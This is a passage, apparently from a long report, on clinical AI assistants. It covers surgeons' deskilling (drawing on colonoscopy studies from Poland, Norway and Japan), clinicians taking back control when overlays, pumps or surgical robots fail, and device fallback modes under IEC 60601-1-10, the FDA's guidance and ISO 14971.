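Deskilling means losing a skill one once had, but a trainee who has always worked with an overlay may never have learned to find the duct without one. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, worry that trainees will learn to verify answers but not to produce them. A clinician whose skills are intact may also look less carefully when the software is off, because she is used to relying on it to find things.

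All three lead to worse results without the assistant, so researchers need different studies to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Study that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Clinicians do worse than they used to even when they try hard, and recover only with practice | Test the same clinicians without the assistant before and after long use |
| Skill never acquired | Trainees who learned with the assistant do worse without it than trainees who never had it | Randomise trainees to learn with or without it, then test everyone without it |
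| Less attention | Clinicians recover quickly once they are alert or the assistant has gone for good | Track eye movements, and compare routine cases with formal tests |

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Sánchez searched for direct evidence on skills after exposure to AI and found only one study. It concerns colonoscopy, a mostly planned examination in which an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

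Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on days without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

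Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The interval follows from the standard error of the difference between two proportions:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂]

SE = √[(0.284 × 0.716) ÷ 795 + (0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 648] ≈ 0.0229, or 2.29 percentage points

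95% interval = 6.05 ± 1.96 × 2.29 = 6.05 ± 4.49, or about 1.6 to 10.5 points

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the formula doesn't account for differences between the patients in the two periods. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

Detection of the most dangerous growths did not drop. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination both before and after the software arrived, and found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

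### Objections to the Polish study

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and busier endoscopists may have spent less time on each examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

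Zhou also criticises the lack of detail on how the researchers selected patients. The paper says the first period included all eligible examinations, but the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201, which looks more like a quota. If so, the apparent rise in workload is also uncertain.

Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. This is the best clue that something besides skill had changed. The simpler explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, though the endoscopists may have lost more skill than the software could make up for.

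Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had made endoscopists worse at working without it, which lowered the comparison group's results. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

Most of the drop came from two centres with high initial rates. The rate fell by 12.1 points from 39.7% at one and by 8.4 points from 29.4% at the other. The counts for the other two centres imply drops of about 1 and 4 points. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains the overall drop less well, unless the researchers chose the centres for their high rates.

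Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may have lost attention rather than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused without AI. They also argue that the passage of time can't explain the result, because the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months, but that is equally a reason to doubt deskilling.

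In one of the letters published in response, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on. They infer that endoscopists wait for the software's markings instead of searching systematically. The experiment supports the attention explanation, but it doesn't show how the same people search after the software is turned off.

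van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". In their view, endoscopists who leave some of the searching to AI may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining, which is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is off or wrong.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say that rigorous trials must establish whether the effect is real. Omer Ahmad makes a much stronger claim in a comment quoted in Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, calling the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

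### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The main contrary result came in June 2026, when Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

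| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but not against a smaller one. However, AI had not improved these endoscopists' results, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

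The less experienced group did better with AI but showed no clear lasting benefit. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but three of the seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the odds ratio was 1.03 after adjusting for differences between endoscopists. They reached the last phase an average of nearly two years after the study began, so ordinary learning could also have hidden some loss of skill.

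Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the Polish effect may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. A fading effect would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill.

The Japanese setting was closer to the Polish one, because endoscopists at a single centre worked both with and without AI during the same period. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023 and found no decline in adenoma detection when endoscopists worked without AI. This study also ran long enough that endoscopists' learning over the period could have hidden a loss of skill.

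A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the Japanese endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers to begin with. Still, the letter gives reason to doubt that the adenoma detection rate measures the skill that matters once software marks the smallest growths.

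### What carries over to emergency surgery

An endoscopist who has become careless can correct the habit at the next examination, but a surgeon may wait much longer for a chance to practise without her overlay. If she removes 60 gallbladders a year and the overlay fails once in 200 operations (both numbers are invented), she would have to work without it about once every three years, perhaps at night on a patient as ill as the 78-year-old woman.

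The colonoscopy studies offer the most support for reduced attention, but that is the least worrying explanation when the team knows the assistant has failed. Almost any surgeon will look hard at the tissue if the overlay goes blank during a difficult dissection, but concentrating won't help if she has lost the skill or never had it.

Which skills are at risk also depends on what the assistant does. An overlay helps the surgeon recognise the anatomy, a task similar to spotting polyps, but the surgeon still does the dissection. An automatic pump takes over all of the anaesthetist's repeated dose adjustments. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes an AI-related loss of manual skill in heart surgery as plausible but not yet established.

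### Fewer open operations for trainees

The nearest surgical precedent is the spread of keyhole surgery, which has left surgeons with less practice in open surgery. They still need that skill when they have to switch from keyhole to open surgery in an emergency. Keyhole surgery replaced open surgery as the standard way to remove a gallbladder in the early 1990s, according to *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy performed by general surgery residents. Is it safe?*.

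*Impact of a simulated laparoscopic training program* gives case numbers for 28 trainees who finished a three-year surgical residency between 2012 and 2015. On average, each performed 117 keyhole gallbladder removals, 25 open ones and 15 exploratory laparotomies (opening the abdomen to find the problem). They therefore did an open gallbladder removal about once every six weeks, always under supervision. They also averaged 91 open appendix removals and 35 keyhole ones, so their open experience varied greatly between operations.

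These figures describe one programme at one time, so they don't show a trend. Laverty and Jindal (2022), in *Could global surgery overcome a decline in surgical cases?*, report that American surgical trainees have been doing fewer open operations. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* found that the total number of hysterectomies (removals of the uterus) done by American trainees in that specialty was stable between 2018 and 2024, but that they did fewer through the abdomen or vagina and more by keyhole surgery. A hospital that counts only the total would not notice that trainees are getting less practice at abdominal and vaginal hysterectomies.

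Case numbers measure practice rather than ability, so they don't prove that recent trainees are worse at open surgery. The precedent is also imperfect, because keyhole surgery replaced the open operation, whereas an overlay leaves the operation the same. Still, the precedent suggests that skills may be most at risk among surgeons who train after a technology becomes routine. Today's experienced surgeons learned to read the anatomy without an overlay, so studying them can't show whether the next generation will learn to do it.

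### AI feedback that builds skill

AI can also help surgeons learn. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 18 early-career surgeons each performed five supervised keyhole gallbladder removals. After each operation, half had a 30-minute online session with an experienced surgeon, who used an AI analysis of the video to discuss what to improve. The other half studied on their own from textbooks or surgical videos.

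| Surgeons achieving the critical view | First operation | Fifth operation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted coaching | 1 of 9 (11%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Self-study | 0 of 9 (0%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

The difference at the fifth operation is large and unlikely to be chance, even with so few surgeons (P = 0.015 by an exact test, which suits small groups). But the self-study group had neither the software nor the coach, so the trial can't show how much the AI contributed. It is also unclear whether experts or the software scored the critical view. Complications during surgery did not differ significantly between the groups.

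The trial excluded acutely inflamed gallbladders and did not test whether the surgeons kept their new skill after the coaching ended. *An artificial intelligence-enhanced coaching mode* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same hospital has since extended the approach to keyhole pancreatic surgery.

The timing of the AI's help may matter a great deal. In the coaching trial, surgeons operated without AI guidance and saw the analysis afterwards, so they had to find the anatomy themselves and then learned what they had missed. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists had help during the examination, and their improvement largely disappeared once they worked without it. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that timing matters, but a hospital that wants to build skill has good reason to try postoperative feedback first.

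### Ways to keep the skill

The simplest countermeasure is to schedule some cases without the assistant. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off" practice, in real work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI.

The Polish study suggests that unaided cases may not be enough to preserve skill. In the second period, its endoscopists performed 47% of their examinations without AI, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, but their detection rate in those examinations was still lower than in the first period. If AI caused the drop, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Surgeons may also need feedback on their unaided cases, as in the coaching trial.

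Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that AI increased detection in an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, so patients examined on days when the AI is switched off may lose a real benefit. It is harder to argue that patients lose out when gallbladder overlays are switched off, because no study has shown that the overlays prevent injuries.

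Simulation lets surgeons practise rare events without risk to a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* cites randomised evidence that virtual-reality training improved performance in real operations. It recommends simulating lost navigation, wrong prompts and emergency conversion, but notes that a simulator can't fully reproduce the pressure of surgery or the variability of living tissue. There is therefore stronger evidence that simulation teaches a skill than that it preserves a rarely used skill for years.

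Aviation is the usual model for such practice. According to Vaishya and Vaish, the US Federal Aviation Administration has said in several safety alerts and advisory circulars that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills, and it expects airlines to have them practise. Such documents are generally guidance rather than binding rules. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a study of pilots as evidence that too much automation weakens manual flying. The study supports the concern but doesn't show that the recommended practice prevents the loss, and Vaishya and Vaish offer no evidence that it does.

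Hospitals would also need to test clinicians without the assistant, and ordinary audits are too small for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22% in one endoscopist's detection rate, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it. A surgeon who removes 60 gallbladders a year does too few operations for such a comparison. It would be more practical to test her each year on a fixed set of difficult videos, in which she has to identify the duct without an overlay. Researchers would have to check that the scores predict how she operates.

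Vaishya and Vaish propose that trainees reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's and then explain any difference. If the woman's surgeon did the same, naming the duct before switching on the overlay, she would practise unaided in every operation as well as guard against automation bias.

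## How a surgeon takes back control

If the coloured overlay goes blank while the surgeon is removing the 78-year-old woman's gallbladder, the surgeon still has both instruments in her hands. If a surgical robot shuts down, the team has to detach it before anyone can reach the patient. Both failures call for a takeover, the clinician's return to working without the assistant, but taking over from the robot may take minutes longer.

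### Noticing, working out, choosing and acting

To take over, a clinician has to notice that something is wrong, work out the state of the patient and the equipment, choose what to do, and do it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) explained why all four steps are harder for someone who has been supervising a machine than for someone who has been doing the work.

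People are slow to notice a failure because even a motivated person can't spend more than about half an hour watching a display that rarely changes. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the crew didn't know about it. Once the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft fell thousands of feet and came within seconds of hitting the Pacific. A pump that keeps a bleeding patient's blood pressure normal hides the bleeding in a similar way.

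The supervisor needs time to work out the situation because they have not been following it continuously. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An anaesthetist who takes over from an automatic pump likewise has to work out from the screen how the dose has changed, while the patient's blood pressure falls.

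Choosing what to do takes longer because people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and takeovers tend to happen in unusual situations. The surgeon's manual skill may also have faded by the time they need to act. Bainbridge added that an out-of-practice operator overshoots when making a correction, then can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the correction, and has to wait to find out.

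She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and that operators should practise a few emergency responses until these become automatic, which gives them time to think. If a process can go wrong within seconds, nobody can take over fast enough, so the safe response has to be automatic too. She also concluded that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of later research, calls this the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they must.

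Bainbridge reasoned mostly from industrial control rooms and offered few measurements. A surgeon using an overlay is also much less detached than a plant operator, because she still watches the tissue and moves the instruments.

### Experiments on taking over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the system fail. After the failure, people took longer to decide if they had low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what it implied. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively following the system's work.

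The delay they measured was in deciding, so a person can be slow to take over even when doing so needs no physical skill. A surgeon whose overlay vanishes could be slow for the same reason if she has been following its colours instead of tracing the ducts herself.

Kaber and Endsley's own experiment separated the parts of a task more finely, using ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards a deadline. In some trials, full control returned to the student three times without warning, for a minute each time. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to be the full report, found that people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions while it worked, but recovered worse when it failed.

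Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises as a system takes over more stages of a task or more of the work within a stage. Higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance while the system worked (a correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of those found that it was worse with more automation.

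The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In surgery, this is roughly the difference between an assistant that informs and one that recommends. Onnasch and colleagues report a correlation of −0.90 between this shift and performance after failure. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because six experiments compared systems on both sides of the shift, but only two of them seem, from the paper's table, to have measured performance after a failure.

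Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and ranks don't show how many seconds people lose when they take over. Jamieson and Skraaning, who run realistic simulator studies of industrial control rooms, doubt that models of this kind predict performance in complex work at all. I expect the direction of the effect to hold in an operating theatre, but I wouldn't use these experiments to estimate its size.

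### Undocking a robot in an emergency

The best-measured way that surgical teams take back control is undocking a robot, which involves no AI. The team detaches the robot's arms from the patient and moves the machine away. They may have to do this within seconds because of severe bleeding, cardiac arrest or, more rarely, a failure of the robot itself.

Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 experts from ten countries how a team should undock a surgical robot in an emergency. At least 80% of those voting agreed on each of 37 statements. In every case, the surgeon at the console should declare the emergency aloud and say which arms to remove, and the team should repeat the instruction and stop all other work. The next steps depend on whether a robotic arm is controlling the bleeding.

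| Task | One arm is holding the bleeding | Nothing controls the bleeding, or the heart has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Removing instruments | The team straightens them, frees them from tissue and takes them out before detaching the arms | The team takes them out immediately, on the console surgeon's order |
| Protecting the patient | The holding arm stays until a keyhole instrument or open surgery controls the bleeding | The anaesthetist leads resuscitation |
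| Moving the robot | Circulating staff wait until the holding arm is off | Circulating staff move it as soon as the arms are clear |
| Opening the abdomen | The surgeon scrubs and comes to the table while the team prepares | A trained bedside assistant may open and pack the abdomen before the surgeon arrives |

Doing the steps in the wrong order can injure the patient. Removing the holding arm too early restarts the bleeding, and moving the robot while an instrument still grips tissue may tear the tissue. Yet the panel never voted on the order of the steps, which the researchers decided afterwards. The panel included only two anaesthetists and no scrub or circulating staff, who do much of the work. No one has tested the plan, even in simulation.

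The spoken declarations make up for the surgeon's distance from the team. Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026) point out in *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* that a closed console takes the surgeon away from the bedside, which reduces situational awareness and rules out gestures and eye contact.

### What training speeds up

Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, timed six teams in Dresden responding to a simulated cardiac arrest. Each team worked in a real operating theatre, with a robot attached to a manikin under the drapes. After the first run, the teams had a debriefing and learned a five-step emergency plan. They repeated the exercise that day and again, unannounced, three to five months later, when some team members had changed.

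Hübler and colleagues also cite two earlier simulation studies, by Patki and by Huser. Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (*Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, 2019) instead simulated a bleeding vessel with 21 gynaecology surgeons and trainees.

| Study | What the clock measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübler and colleagues | Arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
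| Patki | Time to chest compressions | 101 s | 48 s |
| Huser | Time to chest compressions | 71 s | 25 s |
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognising the need to undock to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s |

In Dresden, training mainly shortened the steps before and after undocking the robot. In the last run, teams started undocking after 7 seconds, down from 18 in the first, and lost less time between undocking and compressions. Undocking itself took about 30 seconds in the first run and 33 in the last. In the first run, a third of the teams properly communicated the emergency or turned on the lights. By the last, five of six communicated it and all six turned on the lights.

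The division of labour also mattered. With the da Vinci robot, the bedside assistant removed the camera arm and the right instrument arm, while nurses removed the two left arms. With the Hugo robot, a nurse removed three arms and the assistant only one. Undocking took 41 seconds with Hugo and 21 with da Vinci, but chest compressions began about equally soon, because in five of nine Hugo runs somebody started them once the instruments were out, while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues nevertheless advise waiting until the robot is fully detached, since a team can check that more easily than whether an instrument is still inside the patient.

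All these studies compared people with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may come from repeating the exercise. In the bleeding study, actors played the rest of the team and followed the surgeon's orders, and the surgeons knew the exercise was about speed, so real teams may be slower. But several surgeons said they would have told a real trainee at the bedside to open the abdomen sooner.

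*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, describes a study in which Zattoni and colleagues rehearsed emergency conversion to open surgery 20 times. The time to conversion fell by 55%. Slower attempts had more errors, most often because the team had no clear sequence of tasks.

### A time budget for the gallbladder operation

Suppose the woman's surgeon trusts a wrong label and cuts an artery. In the first version, the surgeon is using ordinary keyhole instruments with an overlay. In the second, the surgeon is using a robot that has stopped responding, so the team must undock it and open the abdomen. The 139 and 89 seconds come from Ballas and colleagues' simulations of pelvic surgery, and all other times in the table are assumptions.

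| Step | Keyhole with overlay | Robot, before training | Robot, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the bleeding | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Working out where it comes from | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Choosing a response and reaching the vessel or opening the abdomen | 10 s | 139 s | 89 s |
| Controlling the bleeding | 10 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| **Total** | **45 s** | **224 s** | **174 s** |

The time the patient has is the amount of blood she can tolerate losing divided by the rate of bleeding. If she can lose only 800 mL, because infection has already lowered her blood pressure, and she bleeds at a steady 200 mL a minute, she has 240 seconds. All three teams would control the bleeding in time, but the untrained robot team would have only 16 seconds to spare. At 300 mL a minute she has 160 seconds, and even the trained robot team would be 14 seconds too late.

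A delay in noticing bleeding can cancel the benefit of training. If blood collected out of the camera's view and the trained robot team took 60 seconds to notice it instead of 10, they would need 224 seconds, as long as the untrained team.

The robot columns show a bad case. If only the AI guidance failed and the robot still responded, the surgeon could press on the vessel with a robotic instrument, and her time would be closer to the keyhole figure. That figure is optimistic, because pressure may not stop the bleeding and she may have to open the abdomen in keyhole surgery too.

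### Overlays, pumps and robots

When an overlay fails before anyone has cut anything, the surgeon usually has time. She can stop dissecting, wash the area, look again and call a colleague, and a pause of a few minutes will rarely harm the patient. She has been operating throughout, so she only has to take back the job of identifying the anatomy. That may still be slow. Bainbridge expected people who follow advice to react more slowly than people who plan their own actions. If the overlay shows a wrong label instead of going blank, the surgeon may never take over.

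Some infusion controllers in closed-loop pumps sound an alarm and switch off when they can't regulate the flow. The anaesthetist then has to take over the dosing at once, before she knows why the pump stopped. With a robot, there is also a physical barrier to taking over, even when the surgeon is fully aware of what is happening.

None of the times above comes from a live operation in which AI guidance failed. The undocking studies used manikins and robots that surgeons controlled directly, and the laboratory experiments used on-screen tasks. The times budgeted for noticing the failure and working out the situation are therefore assumptions, and these are the two steps that AI guidance is most likely to slow.

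A simulation could measure how long a surgeon takes to regain control when the AI overlay fails. Researchers would blank the overlay or show wrong labels on it without warning, then record when the surgeon stops, when she correctly names the structure in front of her and when she resumes dissection. They would also need a comparison group that had operated without an overlay from the start, because an inflamed gallbladder makes surgeons pause even when no overlay has failed.

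## Fallback functions in the device and plans in the hospital

How much time a clinician has to take over depends partly on what the device does when something goes wrong. A drug pump that suddenly stops leaves the anaesthetist less time than one that sounds an alarm and keeps giving a steady dose. Engineers decide the device's response when they design it, and the hospital has to plan for whatever the device can't handle.

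### Rejecting bad input and abstaining

Suppose the pressure sensor on the 78-year-old woman's noradrenaline pump comes loose and reads zero. In the earlier dosing example, the error would jump from 4 to 75 mmHg, and the proportional part of the dose alone would rise from 0.8 to 15 micrograms a minute, although her real pressure hadn't changed. A rule that rejects implausible readings would prevent this, and a maximum dose would limit the damage if the rule failed.

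An overlay needs a similar check on the camera picture. Cosma and colleagues recommend testing software against blood, smoke, condensation, a dirty lens and sudden camera movements, and letting it give no output when the image is unsuitable. They also suggest using earlier frames to tell whether a duct is briefly hidden by an instrument or has left the camera's view.

Software can also withhold an output when its confidence is low. Suppose an overlay labels the duct correctly in 900 of 1,000 frames (invented numbers). It withholds the 200 labels with the lowest confidence, 60 of which are wrong. Of the 800 labels it still shows, 40 are wrong, so the accuracy of the displayed labels is 95%, up from 90% when it showed them all.

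The surgeon gains from the missing labels only if she reads the 200 unmarked frames well enough without them. The software would have labeled 70% of them correctly. By the earlier break-even calculation, a surgeon who is right 80% of the time needs an assistant that is right about 76% of the time, so she is better off without those labels. But frames that are hard for the software are often hard for her too. If her accuracy on them drops to 63%, the break-even figure is 57%, and the withheld labels would have helped her.

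If a blood pressure warning system crashes, the anaesthetist should see "not monitoring" on the screen, and the ordinary pressure alarm should still be on.

### Images unlike the training data

Low confidence is an unreliable sign of trouble because a network can assign very high confidence to an image unlike any in its training data. Its probabilities usually have to add up to 1 across the categories it was trained on. If it has no category for scar tissue, it has to label the scar as duct, fat or liver.

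Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how much an image differs from the training images. In a common method, the network reduces each training image to a list of numbers describing its features, and the program stores the average and spread of these lists. It then calculates how far each new frame's numbers are from the average, relative to the spread, and abstains if the distance exceeds a cut-off.

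This works best when the new image is very different from familiar video. *Beyond Masks and Trajectories* (2026), a paper on generating artificial surgical video, reports such distances for real recordings, using a model trained on keyhole surgery. Familiar video typically scores around 0. Two other collections of keyhole surgery scored 1.85 and 1.96, robotic surgery scored 4.99, and everyday video without surgery scored 5.82.

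A cut-off of 3 would therefore catch the robotic and everyday video but miss a typical clip from the other keyhole collections. Lowering it to 1.8, however, would also flag 3.6% of familiar frames if their scores followed a bell curve, so an overlay running at 25 frames a second would blink off about once a second. The score was built to judge artificial video rather than to protect patients, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

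An inflamed gallbladder may be even harder for a detector of unusual images to catch, because the operation and the camera are the same as in training. The illusion of two ducts in one line is harder still. The image may look entirely ordinary, so the detector will probably miss it.

A hospital can't tell from ordinary test scores which software will work on unfamiliar images, such as those from its own cameras. *RobustSurg* (2025) compares methods for outlining structures in gallbladder surgery. On test images from the same collection as the training images, a standard network had a mean IoU of 0.88. Six of seven other methods, most of them designed for unfamiliar images, scored within 0.02 of that.

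### What the standards require

A device that detects its own failure needs a safe state to switch to. IEC 60601-1-10 is the main international standard for devices that automatically control something in the patient's body. The 2007 edition, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2008) adopted, covers controllers based on neural networks as well as simpler ones. According to its introduction, classical software validation may not be enough to ensure acceptable risk in all patients. *Managing Risk in Automated Medical Device Control Systems*, a summary by the testing company Intertek, explains that the standard sets expectations for how a device behaves in normal and abnormal conditions without prescribing an algorithm.

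The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) takes its definition of a fallback mode from a later edition of the standard. It is the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The FDA's guidance is not binding and makes no specific recommendations about machine learning, but it is detailed about the handover:

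- The fallback mode should not get in the way of a clinician who is taking over.
- Designers should allow for the clinician's reaction time, training and access to the controls.
- The device should explain why it changed mode and what the clinician needs to do.
- It should log every change of mode and every intervention, so that investigators can find the cause later.
- The manufacturer should verify that users can carry out the response the fallback depends on.

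The FDA gives the example of a pump that alerts the clinician when its sensor disconnects and continues at a preset rate. The pump shows how much drug it gave automatically, the recent vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to fix the problem. This information should help the clinician work out more quickly what has been happening, which is the slowest mental step of a takeover. Before automatic control resumes, the clinician enters any drug given by hand so that the device's safety limits take it into account.

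The definition has an important gap, because a fallback mode starts only if the device detects a fault, and a pump that keeps a bleeding patient's pressure normal has no fault to detect. For this case, the FDA separately recommends that a device display past and current doses and warn when it approaches its limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

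IEC 60601-1-10 doesn't apply to overlays, because they control nothing in the body. It also excludes controllers whose feedback doesn't come from the patient, such as one that positions a robot arm using sensors in its joints. IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of surgical robots. Neither standard covers a wrong label on the screen during keyhole surgery without a robot, so the maker has to work out the overlay's safe state from more general rules on risk.

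### Why switching off is not always safe

| Device | What happens if it just switches off | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay | The surgeon still has the live camera picture | Remove all markings and show that guidance is off |
| Noradrenaline pump | Blood pressure may fall within minutes | Continue at a preset dose, sound an alarm and show recent doses |
| Robot arm holding tissue | A limp arm drops the tissue, and a locked arm keeps gripping it | Hold still and let bedside staff release the instrument by hand |

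An overlay is the easiest of the three to make safe, provided that the camera picture stays on the screen if the overlay fails. The plain video should therefore reach the screen without passing through the AI software.

A preset dose is only a temporary fallback for the pump. If the woman starts to bleed or the surgeon releases pressure on a large vessel, the right dose changes and the pump can no longer determine it. The preset dose also has to come from a period when the readings were reliable, because a pump that has been giving far too much through its own fault should not continue at that rate.

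Holding still is usually best for a robot arm because the arm may be pressing on a bleeding vessel. Staying in place becomes dangerous if the patient moves or the team has to open the abdomen. A manual release matters in cases like the Japanese hysterectomy that Kizaki and colleagues described, in which the robot shut down while an instrument was gripping tissue.

### One line of a hazard analysis

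ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, gives manufacturers a method for making such choices. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then updates the analysis as reports arrive from hospitals. The FDA recommends this standard for closed-loop devices and groups the causes of hazards by whether they relate to the patient, the device or its use.

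Here is one invented line for a gallbladder overlay:

| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old marking that looks current | The software stalls while the camera moves on | The surgeon cuts the common bile duct | A separate timer clears all markings after 0.2 seconds without a new result | The timer fails, or the surgeon acts within the 0.2 seconds |

Suppose the software stalls just before clipping in 1 of 2,000 operations, and in 1 of 20 such cases the surgeon would cut the wrong duct because of the old marking. The risk would be 1 injury in 40,000 operations. A timer that works 99% of the time would lower it to 1 in 4 million.

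The timer does not reduce the risk from labels that are fresh but wrong. If the overlay shows such a label just before clipping in 1 of 200 operations, and the surgeon again follows it in 1 of 20 of those, the risk is 1 in 4,000, ten times the original risk from stalling. Makers can prevent overt failures far more easily than silent ones, so a long list of controlled hazards may be a poor guide to the total risk.

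ISO 14971 puts safer design first, then protective measures such as the timer, and warnings and training last. This order makes sense for emergency surgery, where a warning in the manual protects the patient only if a tired surgeon remembers it. The manufacturer must also check whether any of these measures creates new hazards, such as an overlay that distracts the surgeon by repeatedly disappearing.

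### A fallback procedure before clipping

The woman's surgeon is about to clip what she believes is the cystic duct when the overlay freezes, or colours the same structure as the common bile duct. The procedure below combines steps for the software with established advice for unclear anatomy, which comes from the Safe Cholecystectomy Program of SAGES, an American society of keyhole surgeons, and from the Tokyo Guidelines 2018 on gallbladder inflammation. Neither source was written for AI failures.

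| Step | In this operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | The surgeon clips and cuts nothing, and tells the team why | Guidance recommends a pause before clipping; using an AI failure as the trigger is inferred |
| 2. Clear the display | A colleague turns off the overlay and confirms that the picture is live | Inferred from advice by Cosma and colleagues |
| 3. Reassess the anatomy | The surgeon cleans the lens, washes the area, changes the traction and checks all three conditions of the critical view | Guidance |
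| 4. Call a colleague | A second surgeon looks at the plain video before hearing what the overlay showed | Guidance recommends the call; withholding the overlay's answer is inferred |
| 5. Image the ducts | The team takes an X-ray with dye in the ducts, or uses another method available that night | Guidance |
| 6. Change the operation | The surgeon removes only part of the gallbladder or converts to open surgery | Guidance |
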